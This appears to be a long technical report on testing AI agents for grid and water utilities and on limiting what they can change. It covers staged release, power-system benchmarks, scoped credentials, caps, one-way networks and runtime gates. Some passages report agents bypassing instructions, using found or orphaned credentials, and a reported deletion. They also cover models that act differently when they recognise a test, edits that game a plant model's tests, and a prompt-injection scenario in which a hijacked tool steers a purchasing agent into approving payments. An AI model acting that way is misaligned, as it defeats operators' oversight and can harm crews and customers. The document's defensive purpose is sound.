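A test result applies only to the kind of input tested. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody has a method for converting a result from one environment to another.

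Suppose 1% of a utility's messages arrive during storms, when crews write in a hurry and several lines fail at once. A random sample of 3,000 messages contains about 30 storm messages. If the agent gets all 3,000 right, its overall failure rate is at most about one in 1,000, but its failure rate on storm messages could be nearly 10%. On a day when all 200 messages are about a storm, 19 false entries would be consistent with the test.

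Errors in live use may also depend on each other, although the bound assumes they are independent. If the agent closes the wrong work order, it handles the next message about that job using a database that is already wrong, and one mistake can lead to several.

The mix of inputs can also change after the test. CISA and its partners warn that a model may become less accurate when it receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change to a production process. An agent that reads messages could also become less accurate when a new contractor uses its own abbreviations.

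### A new model or a new prompt

The calculation also assumes that the agent stays the same throughout the test and afterwards. An agent changes when someone replaces its model, edits its prompt, rewrites a tool's description or adds documents for it to search. A 150-day test could outlast the version it started with. Suppliers often let customers keep a particular version for a while but eventually withdraw it.

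It is hard to know how much of the old evidence still applies. Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A one-word edit to the prompt is also not necessarily a small change to the agent. The cautious assumption is that any such change voids the numerical claim until the new version has passed its own test.

The utility can make that test much quicker by saving its messages. Once staff have established the correct status for 30,000 of them, 100 copies of the new version can process them all in a few hours. Nobody has to check the writes that match the statuses staff established. But the saved messages must still resemble current ones, and the tool results that go with them must be realistic.

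If engineers reuse the same messages and keep rewriting the prompt until the agent gets all 30,000 right, they may have fitted the prompt to those messages. The result is then poor evidence of how the agent will handle new ones. They need a separate test set that nobody used while adjusting the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, even when nobody has deliberately changed the agent, because the databases and tools around it change. CISA and its partners advise operators to set performance thresholds below which a process returns to a system without AI. Operators using such a threshold will detect a large drop in accuracy sooner than a small one. If errors rise from one in 10,000 writes to one in 1,000, an agent that makes 200 writes a day will still average only one error every five days.

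### Counting earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, this prior knowledge has the same weight as b earlier trials without failure, and the limit becomes roughly 3/(b + n). If a utility counts half of the old version's 30,000 failure-free messages towards the new version, it needs only 15,000 more, or 75 days of live use. But the formula provides no basis for counting half rather than a tenth or nine tenths.

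A supplier's track record gives limited evidence that its next version will be reliable. If all n earlier versions met a requirement and testers know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that is 6/7, so the sixth version has a one in seven chance of not meeting the requirement. They conclude that a good track record combined with a long failure-free test is better evidence than either alone, but not dramatically better.

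### Testing rare cases on purpose

The utility can also collect storm messages deliberately. It needs about 3,000 to show that the agent's failure rate in storms is at most one in 1,000. Random sampling would take 300,000 messages, or four years of traffic, to find that many. Deliberate collection is a good use of testing time because the messages most likely to cause a dangerous error may be a tiny part of the total.

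Stress testing works only for kinds of message that someone has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs. A steel beam that has carried twice its normal load will carry the normal load, but software has no comparable scale of difficulty. An agent that handles every storm message correctly could still close the wrong work order on a quiet day because a crew wrote "finished".

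### Leaving the safety claim to something else

A utility can avoid most of the problem by ensuring that no safety claim depends on the agent. CISA and its partners advise this for operational technology, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Suppose a test shows that an agent sends at most one dangerous pump command in 10,000. At 200 commands a day, that is up to 7.3 dangerous commands a year. If a separate pressure switch fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and its failures are unrelated to the agent's, a dangerous command takes effect at most about once in 137 years. This is 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 range. Showing the same rate by testing the agent alone would take about 410 years at 200 commands a day.

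The agent's failure rate still matters in this design. A switch designed for one demand every few years would now face seven a year. That moves it to the hourly scale in IEC 61508, so its designers would have to reassess it. The switch also does not help with a false permit.

### Standards for AI in functional safety

Existing functional-safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, according to a proposal for a new standard published by BSI, the British standards body. The main document so far is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The pump and its pressure switch belong to the last group. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but does not set requirements.

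The planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. ISO/IEC cancelled an earlier single-document project in May 2024 and split the work into separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The part with examples is the furthest along on public record. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is an intermediate stage, and no part of the series appears to be in force yet.

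TS 22440 will not replace IEC 61508. The German standards body DIN, in its entry *Artificial intelligence*, describes the requirements part of TS 22440 as a document for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. CISA and its partners say that current AI standards mostly address office IT rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

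## Simulators, test systems and staged release

Staged release means moving an agent from simulation to observation, then to limited authority and finally to wider authority, with a test to pass at each step. CISA and its partners recommend a similar order for operational technology in section 3.3 of their guidance. Operators start on test infrastructure, where crude simulations let them repeat tests quickly, then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. The AI goes into production, where it is tested further, only after "sufficient testing". The guidance does not define "sufficient", so each operator has to decide which results should stop an agent from moving to the next stage.

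### A switching agent

Suppose an electricity company wants an agent to plan switching on its distribution grid, the local network that carries power from substations to homes. Line 14 needs a repair. It belongs to feeder A, one of the main lines out of a substation, and the homes beyond it draw 120 amps. A normally open switch can link those homes to the neighbouring feeder B. A correct plan has three steps:

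1. Close the link to feeder B.
2. Open the switch at the far end of line 14, so that only feeder B supplies the homes.
3. Open the switch at the near end, which leaves line 14 dead.

If the agent puts step 3 first, the homes lose supply. If it leaves out step 2, line 14 stays live from feeder B, even though the switch towards its usual substation is open. The plan's safety also depends on the load on feeder B, which can carry 400 amps. The transfer adds 120 amps, which takes the feeder from its normal 250 to 370. On a hot afternoon, when the feeder already carries 310, the same transfer would overload it by taking it to 430.

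### Recorded cases

The cheapest test uses past switching jobs and needs no simulator. Engineers collect 500 jobs, each with the original request, the network data at the time and the plan the control room approved. The agent writes its own plan for each job, and comparing its plans with the approved ones reveals misread requests, wrong switch numbers and missing steps within hours. A single plan that omits the switch at the far end of the line should keep the agent from moving to the next release stage, even if the other 499 are perfect, because that error could kill someone.

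Recorded plans can't show whether a different plan would have worked. If the control room used feeder B and the agent chooses feeder C, someone has to calculate what would have happened on feeder C.

### Simulated grids

A physics simulator does that calculation. A steady-state simulator takes the switch positions, loads and line data and computes the currents and voltages once the grid has settled. It would show the 430 amps on feeder B. A dynamic simulator also computes what happens in the seconds before the grid settles, when a disturbance can make voltages swing or generators lose step with each other.

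*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is a steady-state benchmark with a hidden evaluator that recalculates what the agent reports. An evidence log records every tool call and its result, so the evaluator can distinguish claims based on a calculation from claims that only look plausible.

In the pilot, agents search a 39-bus test network for the most damaging pairs of simultaneous failures. The network has 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. An agent may calculate the exact damage for only 80 pairs before submitting the 20 it ranks as worst. The evaluator has calculated the exact damage for all 1,035.

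On average, GPT-5.5 submitted 6 of the true worst 20 pairs with evidence, compared with 1.6 for random choice and 10.4 for a simple script that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines. The script used a ranking tool that GPT-5.5 could also call, so the agent could have matched the script by checking the first 80 pairs in the ranking. A company that gets this result should use the script rather than the agent.

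The log also shows whether a model failed to find a danger or found it but did not report it. An older model, Command-R, found an average of 2.6 of the 20 worst cases but called the submit function in only one of eight runs, so its score for reported cases was 0.4.

Two of the benchmark's other measures are easy to misread. The worst pair that GPT-5.5 checked was, on average, 96% as severe as the true worst pair, but random choice reached 93%. The "false-safe rate" is the share of dangerous cases missing from the agent's evidence-backed report. The pilot counts 52 pairs as dangerous but lets the agent report only 20, so even a perfect agent would leave out 32 of them, or 62%. A utility that adopts this measure should let the agent report every dangerous pair.

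The pilot uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage limits, reactive power and transformer tap controls, so it would pass a switching plan that left homes at the end of feeder B with too little voltage. Mylonas and colleagues say the calculation does not replace a full security analysis.

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) covers dynamic studies and runs each AI model ten times. In one task, the agent repairs the computer model of a solar plant whose control settings make it oscillate. The agent may change only four settings, in at most five rounds, and gets no credit if it edits anything else. This rule matters because an unauthorised edit can also make the plant model pass its tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine.

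In the other task, the agent ranks ten short circuits, simulates the three worst and tests remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed nine, Haiku 4.5 completed seven, and a small Qwen model completed none. Most of the failed Haiku and Qwen runs failed because of errors in operating the simulator, not in judging severity. The score therefore partly measures how well the agent works with one commercial program, and a utility with different software would have to repeat the test. The prompt also laid out the procedure in seven steps, so the task provides little evidence of how an agent would plan a study on its own.

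The completed runs still contained errors. After one of the short circuits, the lowest voltage in the network was 66% of normal, while the five models that finished gave values from 68% to 72%. The paper calls such errors small, but all five understated the voltage drop. For another fault, the errors were smaller and tended to overstate the severity.

Both benchmarks give the agent accurate data about the grid. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) instead simulates both the true grid, which only the evaluator can see, and the company's model of it, built from company records. Xia tests requests to let solar plants export more power, which are unsafe if they would push the voltage above a limit. A check against the company's model approved 3% of the unsafe requests when the records were correct, and 42% when they listed one solar plant on the wrong phase (the wrong one of the three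 conductors that carry the supply). Xia placed all the requests close to the limit, so these are not the rates to expect in daily use.

A wrong switch position in the records is the more likely problem for a switching agent. When a section of the grid received power through a different switch from the one recorded, a check against the company's model alone approved 44% of unsafe requests. Adding a statistical test of whether the measurements fit the model reduced this to zero, but the combined check also rejected every safe request and would continue to until someone corrected the records.

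Xia also tested language models as agents and gave them customers' meter readings as a separate source. When the phase labels were wrong, Claude Haiku 5.5 caused a violation in 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet 5.5 in 1 and Opus 5.5 in none, while a script that relied on the company's model caused violations in 13. The numbers are too small to rank the three models, but they show the value of the design. A simulator built from the same records as the agent's data contains the same mistakes, so testers should plant errors in the agent's copy and keep the true grid hidden from the agent.

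The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a testbed for agents in power systems and operational technology. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, so they can fail to measure how a system performs after deployment. Stormbreaker's "configuration transfer" experiments vary one or more parts of the set-up, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect, while its "limit discovery" experiments make a scenario harder until the model fails.

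Testers could add simultaneous faults until the switching agent's plans go wrong. If that happens at four faults, the company might let the agent plan for no more than two. But like any stress-tested software, the agent could still fail on an easier case.

Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, to which users upload a model to measure how well it resists attack, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Both announcements describe designs and give no results. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* mentions a similar project at Sandia National Laboratories, STAISYS, which tests AI in simulated energy infrastructure. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from tests under hostile pressure. It put teams of language-model operators in a simulated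 nuclear control room, and the plant lost a critical safety function in 8.7% to 12.1% of attack sessions, depending on the model.

### Virtual and real controllers

A grid simulator usually treats a switch as a value that is either open or closed, but on a real grid the agent's command goes to a controller that can reject it. CISA and its partners note that a virtual controller, which is a software copy of the controller's program, can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter.

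This step reveals faults in how the agent and the equipment exchange messages. Many grid controllers, for example, require one message to select a switch and a second to operate it, and they cancel the selection if the second message is late. An agent that takes 26 seconds to produce its next tool call, as long as GridMind took to produce its summary, would always miss a 10-second limit. Testers can also drop the controller's reply after the switch has closed and observe whether the agent checks the switch position or sends the command again. An agent that continues its plan after a command is refused should not advance to the next stage, because it could disconnect the homes' supply without having closed the link.

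Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the software copies with real controllers and protection relays, which open a circuit when they detect a fault. A simulator computes the grid's currents and voltages in real time and feeds them to the relay as electrical signals. When the relay sends a trip command, the simulator opens the matching switch in its model and recalculates the currents.

Suppose the agent closes the link to feeder B after the homes have already lost supply. Their transformers can draw several times their normal current for a fraction of a second, and a sensitive relay may respond by opening the circuit again. A steady-state simulator shows only the final 370 amps. The test would reveal the trip and how the agent responds. If the agent closes the switch again without finding out why the relay opened it, promotion should stop, because the next trip could be due to a cable lying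 on the ground.

This step is slow because the tests run in real time. One test rig can run at most 1,440 one-minute scenarios a day, so engineers have to choose scenarios based on problems found earlier. The rig is also only as realistic as its grid model, which doesn't include faults such as a rusted switch that reports "open" while one of its contacts is still closed.

### Copies of a system of record

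An agent that writes to a permit database needs a copy of that database as its simulator. Testers restore the copy to the database's state at a chosen past moment, give the agent the request that arrived then, and compare the result with what experienced staff consider correct. The copy must not be able to send messages to crews, and the test environment must not contain credentials that work in production, like those the PocketOS agent found.

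CISA and its partners advise against exposing production data in test environments, so the company masks the copy by replacing names and phone numbers with invented ones. The replacements have to be consistent. If a fitter becomes "Person 52" in the list of crews, the permits must use the same name, or the agent will fail for reasons that don't exist in live use. Masking can also make the test too easy. If it renames lines 14 and 41 "Ash" and "Oak", the test can't show whether the agent would confuse the two numbers.

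After the agent handles each request, a program compares every table with its state before the request. If the request is "line 14 finished, close the permit", the only changes should be one closed permit and one released hold. Any other changed row is a failure, so the comparison catches an agent that closes the right permit but also closes another crew's.

Comparing only the final states of the two databases can miss an error that the agent has already corrected. If the agent marks line 14 as de-energised at 8:40 and changes it back at 8:42, the databases match, but in live use a scheduling program could have read the false status before the correction. Testers should compare the log of changes as well. With a copy of the database, they can also save an order, drop the confirmation and count the orders that result. This tests for lost replies, which published fault tests leave out.

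Recorded requests can stop making sense once the agent makes a different decision from the one in the record. If a clerk issued a permit and the agent refuses it, the next recorded message, "crew has started work", describes something that could not have happened. Each request therefore needs its own starting copy of the system, but testing this way never reveals errors that build on earlier ones. To find those, the company would need simulated crews whose messages respond to what the agent has done.

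### Observation without authority

In the next step, which engineers often call shadow mode, the agent receives live data and produces plans but has no credentials to carry them out. Section 3.3 of the guidance goes straight from test systems to production, without a stage in which the system only observes. But elsewhere CISA and its partners describe a maintenance tool with read-only access, and recommend pushing data out of the OT network instead of giving an AI system a standing connection into it. An agent in shadow mode can work the same way.

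Live observation reveals conditions that test designers didn't think of, such as readings that arrive late, two crews using the same nickname for different lines, or a network diagram that still shows a switch removed last year. It also shows the true mix of easy and hard requests.

A shadow trial, in which the agent plans jobs but the operators carry out their own plans, can't show the effects of actions that nobody took. Suppose the agent plans 400 switching jobs over a year and its plan matches the operators' in 380. The real outcomes of those 380 jobs are evidence about the agent's plans too. In the other 20, the operators' plan went ahead, so nobody learned what the agent's would have done to the grid. Only those 20 jobs could show whether the agent is better or worse than the operators. A simulator can estimate the missing outcomes, but its estimates leave out whatever it doesn't model.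 Even a match proves little if both plans relied on the same wrong record.

Observation, in which the agent reads live data but its commands aren't carried out, mainly tests the first write in a plan with several steps. When the agent sends "close the link", the software has to return a reply. If the reply is that the command had no effect, the agent can't continue with its plan, and if it is "closed", the next live reading contradicts it.

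The company should normally keep the agent's plans from the operators until they have made their own, since an operator who has read the agent's plan may simply follow it. But if the agent's output suggests that a crew is about to touch a live line, someone has to pass on the warning at once, even if doing so weakens the experiment.

### Limited live authority

The agent's own actions first have real effects when it receives limited authority. The company might let it operate link switches on five feeders with plenty of spare capacity, during working hours while an operator watches.

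Each action then also tests the simulator. Before the link closes, the simulator predicts that feeder B will carry 370 amps. If the meter then shows 372, the prediction was good, but a reading of 420 means the feeder is already over its limit and the company's model of it is wrong. In that case, further switching should stop until someone has found the cause, even if the agent acted reasonably on the data it had.

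Success at this step is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on the rest of the grid. Mistakes are less likely to cause overloads on feeders with spare capacity, so even an agent that never checks for overloads would do well there. It is safer to extend the agent's authority in one way at a time, for example to more heavily loaded feeders first and to night work later, because the cause of a new problem is then easier to find.

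### Criteria for promotion

The guidance does not define "sufficient testing", so the company should write down its criteria before each step begins. The table gives possible criteria for the switching agent.

| Step | Results that should stop promotion |
|---|---|
| Recorded cases | A plan that leaves the work area live or names the wrong switch |
| Simulated grid | An overload or low voltage in a plan the agent reported as safe; worse results than a simple script |
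| Virtual controllers | A repeated command after a lost reply, without a check of the switch; a next step after a refused command |
| Real controllers | A switch closed again after a relay trip with no known cause |
| Observation | A plan that would have endangered a crew; a clearly higher error rate than in the simulator |
| Limited authority | A command outside the permitted feeders; a measured current more than 10% from the prediction |

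A single event is enough to meet most of these criteria. If the company sets a permitted error rate instead, the rate it wants to rule out determines how many trials it needs. Good results at one step should not offset bad results at another.

When the company changes the model or edits the prompt, the agent repeats the stages, starting with the recorded cases. The automated steps may then take only days, but a year of observation can't be sped up, so the company will be tempted to skip it for a change that looks minor. A shorter observation period is easier to defend if the old and new versions first process the same data saved from live operation and engineers review every plan that differs.

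### From test results to live use

A simulator contains only the faults that someone has programmed into it. Tsybina and colleagues' agent failed because a cache returned old numbers, and no model of a power grid includes a cache. Zhang and colleagues list the realism of protection models among the limits of their benchmark, so an agent could do well there and still fail when a real relay behaves differently from the simulated one. The company can list what each simulator leaves out and assign every item to a later test or a safeguard, but the list will not include omissions that nobody has thought of.

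Rare events are under-represented at every step that uses real data. An event that happens once in five years has about a 5% chance of falling within a three-month observation period. CISA and its partners say that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data. Testers can simulate a storm at any time, but real storms cause several problems at once. Lines fail while the phone network is down and some switch-position data is hours old. Testing each problem separately could miss a failure that occurs only when they happen together.

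An agent may also behave differently when its input shows that it is in a test. Test input often has recognisable features, such as round numbers or a function called "simulate_switch". The 39-bus network in PowerAgentBench and the 123-bus feeder that Xia adapted appear in many research papers, so their descriptions are probably in the models' training data. During safety tests, some models have written that the situation looked like a test.

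If a model has learned to produce more careful answers in text that resembles an exam, its test results will overstate how carefully it will behave in operation. This can happen without anything like deception. A model can also be less careful in a test environment, because deleting things is routine there.

The company can partly measure how signs of a test change the agent's behaviour by running the same 1,000 requests in two versions. One has the usual signs of a test, and the other has realistic names, irregular loads and the tool names used in live operation. If the agent leaves out a switching step in 2 plans in the first version and 15 in the second, the second number is the better estimate for live operation, though it may still be too low if the testers overlooked some signs of a test in that version.

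Observation also lets engineers compare the agent's errors on live requests with its errors in the simulator. If it makes more errors on live requests, either those requests are harder or the setting has changed its behaviour. Engineers can tell which by replaying the saved live requests in the simulator. If the errors persist, the requests were harder. If they disappear over repeated runs, something about the test setting is affecting the agent, and its earlier simulator results are no longer a good reason to promote it.

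## Limiting what an agent is able to change

Some of an agent's errors will get past every test, so a company also needs limits that still hold when the agent is wrong. Suppose the water company never wants the inlet valve of its reservoir more than 60% open, because a faster flow would stir up sediment. It can instruct the agent in its prompt not to open the valve beyond 60%. It can set a permission, so that the system receiving the agent's commands rejects any setting above 60%. Or it can fit a steel stop that physically prevents the valve from opening further.

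An instruction not to exceed a limit makes a command for 100% less likely, because it is part of the text from which the model generates the command, but it can't block the command once the agent sends it. A permission still works at that point, because a separate program compares the requested value with the limit, regardless of why the model produced 100. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass even system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

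Permissions can fail if an administrator enters the wrong limit or the agent finds another credential. According to *Back to the Future* (August 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find orphaned credentials, which still work although nobody manages them. The steel stop holds in both cases, but a fitter has to change it by hand even when there is a good reason for the change.

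Instructions are still worth writing, since they reduce the number of bad commands that the other limits have to stop.

### A separate identity for each agent

The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a request for comments, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply it when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and they leave the question open. A company can partly avoid this problem by listing the changes it wants made instead of the steps the agent might take. For example, an agent that records meter readings may look things up in any order, but it only needs to change one field.

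The database can apply such a limit only if it can distinguish the agent from a person. According to NIST, people commonly let agents use their personal logins. If a dispatcher does this, the agent gets all her rights and the log records its changes under her name. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told the US government that current practices with AI "frequently violate foundational security principles".

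ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and refusing access to any agent not listed in a central register. CISA and its partners want logs for operational technology (OT) to show the AI's identity separately from those of users and ordinary machines.

### Credentials for one task

Many programs identify themselves with an API key that never expires. Anyone who has the key can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file.

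A credential for a single task works as follows:

1. The agent proves its identity to an issuing service and names the task, such as recording a reading for meter 30518.
2. The service checks that the agent is on the register and that a task for this meter is open.
3. It issues a token that names the operation, the meter and an expiry time five minutes away.
4. The database accepts the token for that operation on that meter, and rejects it for anything else or after five minutes.

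Companies can build most of these limits from existing standards. OAuth 2.0 is commonly used to issue tokens with limited rights, and its Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more detailed limits. Another extension ties a token to a secret key. Software must prove it has the key to use the token, so a token copied from a log file is useless on its own.

Expiry limits how long a token can be used, but not how much damage it can do in that time. The PocketOS deletion took 9 seconds, so a five-minute token with the same rights would have been enough to carry it out. Expiry would, however, have disabled a token left in a file for months.

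### Separate test and production access

A credential for the test copy of a database should fail in production, and the test network should have no connection to the production network. If an agent mistakes the production database for the test copy and tries to delete data, it will get an error message instead.

This separation is hard to maintain on a developer's computer, where an agent often runs under the developer's account and can access whatever the developer can. NIST suggests running such agents in a sandbox, for example a container that exposes only a few files and services.

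Logs need similar protection, because an agent that can write to them could delete the only record of its own mistake. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

### Permission checks at every call

Suppose an agent has permission to operate switches on feeder B when it starts work at 8:00. At 9:10 the company withdraws the permission because contractors have arrived. If the software checked the agent's permission only at start-up, the agent can still operate a switch at 9:15.

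ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar failure in a customer-support agent. The agent relies on authorisation decisions made at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can call account functions that should have required a fresh check. They recommend that one central service decide whether to authorise each request. If that service is down, the database should refuse the write, so the agent stops working too.

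A permission check shows only that the agent is allowed to make this kind of change. Judging whether the change is safe at that moment requires a separate check.

### Narrow operations instead of free commands

Databases accept commands in a language called SQL. This one changes the reading of a single meter:

UPDATE meters SET reading = 4120 WHERE meter_id = 30518

Without its WHERE clause, the same command sets the reading of every meter in the table to 4120, and the database accepts both versions.

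A typed operation is a function whose inputs each have a fixed kind and range. The water company could give its agent a function called record_reading, which takes one meter number and one reading. Ordinary code then builds the SQL command, always with a WHERE clause that limits the change to that meter. The agent can still enter the wrong meter or the wrong reading, but it cannot request a change to all meters.

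*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, recommends the same approach for messages that cross into a control network. A program should check each message against a "known good" description and let through only those that match. It should also decode any encoded content and check what is inside. A free-text notes field in a work-order system can leave a gap similar to unchecked encoded content. If another program acts on the notes, an agent can use them to get around the limits of a narrow operation.

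Listing forbidden commands is a weaker method, because someone has to think of every harmful one. If the list blocks only DELETE, an agent can still destroy the same data by overwriting every field with a blank.

### Caps on changes

Caps limit the number, size or rate of an agent's changes. The counter has to be outside the agent and cover all its copies, including any sub-agents it creates. Otherwise, ten copies with separate caps of 50 changes each could make 500 changes in total.

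Suppose customers of the water company email about 300 meter readings a day, and an agent enters them with record_reading, a function that changes one field. The function allows at most 50 records in any 60 minutes, and accepts a reading only if it is 0 to 60 cubic metres above the last one billed. A typical household uses about 10 cubic metres a month, and water costs $3 per cubic metre. Every hour, a clerk compares the agent's entries with the emails.

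The largest error in one record is 60 cubic metres, for example if the agent records a use of 60 for an empty house. Before the clerk's next check, the agent can therefore cause a total error of:

50 records × 60 cubic metres = 3,000 cubic metres

3,000 cubic metres × $3 = $9,000

The company has 200,000 meters. The table compares this agent with one that has general write access to the same database.

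| | Limited operation | General write access |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | One field | Any field, including addresses and bank details; whole tables |
| Records before the next check | 50 | 200,000 |
| Largest error in one reading | 60 cubic metres | 999,999 cubic metres, if the field holds six digits |
| Billing error if every reading is wrong by 60 cubic metres | $9,000 | $36 million |
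| Time needed to change every record | 167 days | Seconds or minutes |

The $9,000 maximum error depends on how the company writes the rules. If the counter resets at half past each hour and the clerk checks on the hour, the agent can make 50 changes before the reset and 50 after it between checks, which doubles the possible error. The allowed range also has to start from the last billed reading. If it started from the last entry, the agent could raise one meter's reading 50 times in a row and put the whole $9,000 on one customer's bill.

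The calculation also holds only if the true reading is within the range. If a leak pushes a household's use to 400 cubic metres, the function rejects the correct reading but would accept 10, an error of 390. Rejected readings therefore need to go to a clerk.

How well a cap limits errors depends on how soon someone checks the agent's changes. If nobody looks at the entries from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can change 3,200 records, and the error could reach $576,000.

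### Keeping agents out of control networks

Permissions are harder to enforce in OT. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says many OT systems "were designed for safety and reliability, not cyber security". With older control protocols, such as the original Modbus, a controller can't check who sent a command, so any computer that can reach it can write to it. The network therefore has to block writes that the agent isn't permitted to make.

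The riskiest arrangement is standing inbound access, which permanently allows a program in the office to start a connection to the control network. NCSC and its partners recommend starting all connections from inside the control network instead. The plant's historian database sends its readings to a copy in a demilitarised zone, a separate network segment between the office and the plant. The agent queries the copy and never connects to the original. CISA and its partners also favour one-way transfer, so that the AI system does not become a permanent path for attackers.

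A data diode's hardware can carry signals in only one direction, so nobody can enable two-way traffic by changing a setting. However, the diode doesn't check the data it carries. It also can't return a confirmation, so the sender can't detect a lost reading. The agent may then be working from old data, so every reading needs a time stamp.

A diode that only lets data out also blocks every command from the office. To let the agent request changes, the company needs a broker, an intermediary in the demilitarised zone. NCSC and its partners recommend brokers for outsiders such as a supplier's engineers, and the company could adapt the idea for its agent. To raise the reservoir pump's starting level to 2.5 metres, the agent, which never has a credential for the PLC, leaves a request with the broker. A program inside the control network connects outward, collects the request, checks its format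 and range, and shows it to an operator, who decides whether to apply it.

This takes longer than a direct command, so it suits settings that change a few times a day. The pump must also keep running if the broker or the agent fails, with the PLC using the last level it accepted.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its permissions because someone with fewer permissions led it to do so. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write any file in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

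The compiler had one set of rights from the user and another from Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and nobody could give it one for the billing file unless they already had one.

ASD's ACSC and its partners apply the idea to an agent that manages purchasing. In their scenario, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.

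The agent has permission to approve payments, so checking only its permissions at every call would not be enough. The check also has to cover whose request the agent is carrying out.

Language models are especially easy to confuse in this way. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. An email, a note in a work order or a tool's reply can therefore act as an instruction. He thinks this weakness may never be completely fixed, and he recommends safeguards outside the model. He also passes on the rule that, while processing text from someone, a model should have no more rights than that person.

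For the meter agent, this means a token that covers only the meters of the customer who sent the email. The database then rejects any change to a neighbour's meter, even if the email requests it. This also blocks ordinary mistakes, such as entering 30581 instead of 30518.

An accident is unlikely to reach the $9,000 maximum, because that would take the largest possible error in all 50 records. An attacker who manipulates the agent can aim for it, so a company should plan for that amount. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

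### Whether narrow permissions make agents useless

An agent that can change only one field may seem too limited to be useful. Hardy's experience at Tymshare gives this objection some support. Every time the company tightened its rules for opening files, it broke legitimate programs, and the rules eventually needed 14 logical operators. Similarly, if 900 emails arrive on the last day of a billing period, the meter agent would need 18 hours to enter the readings.

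The limits apply only to what the agent writes, so it can still work out which meter and which number a customer means by "it's the one under the sink, four one two zero I think".

The company should also log every refusal. If most of the refused requests were legitimate, it can relax the limit by allowing another operation or raising a cap. Tripling the cap on the last day of the billing period would cut the 18 hours to six but raise the possible error to $27,000 an hour, and the company can decide whether the faster service is worth that risk.

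Each refusal should include where the agent can send the request instead, because an agent left with no alternative may look for another way to make the change. Repeated refusals also deserve attention. David C points out that failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack, though they can also come from a faulty prompt.

The objection holds for some work. Repairing an unfamiliar fault that involves several systems may require changes that nobody thought to list. The agent can then investigate and propose a repair for an engineer to carry out.

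### Wrong actions within the limits

Suppose the electricity company applies all these measures to the agent that updates its permit database. The agent has its own identity and a five-minute token for line 14. It can only set the status of one line at a time, to one of four values, at most ten times an hour. If it again mistakes a planned switching step for a completed one and records the live line as "de-energised", the entry breaks none of the limits.

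A lower cap on the number of changes wouldn't make it safe for an agent to edit permit statuses. One false status can kill someone, so even a cap of one change an hour is too high. Caps work for water bills because the harm is the sum of many small errors, each of which the company can correct with a refund.

Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination, and permissions that cover each command separately don't prevent this. For example, an agent may have good reasons to close a station's outlet valve and to start its pump, but doing both can over-pressurise the pipe between them.

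The company could let the agent draft the status change but not make it. The scheduling program would then read the false status only if a person had accepted the draft. That person would have to check the line itself, since the draft contains only the agent's interpretation of the message.

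## Checking each action before it takes effect

The safety of a permitted command often depends on the state of the equipment when the command arrives. A runtime gate checks that state, then accepts or blocks the command before it takes effect.

The gate needs a safe envelope, the set of system states and settings in which the company accepts operation as safe. Let x be the current state, u the proposed action and S the safe envelope. The gate accepts u only if both conditions hold:

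f(x, u) ∈ S

f_c(x, u) ∈ S for every failure c on a list

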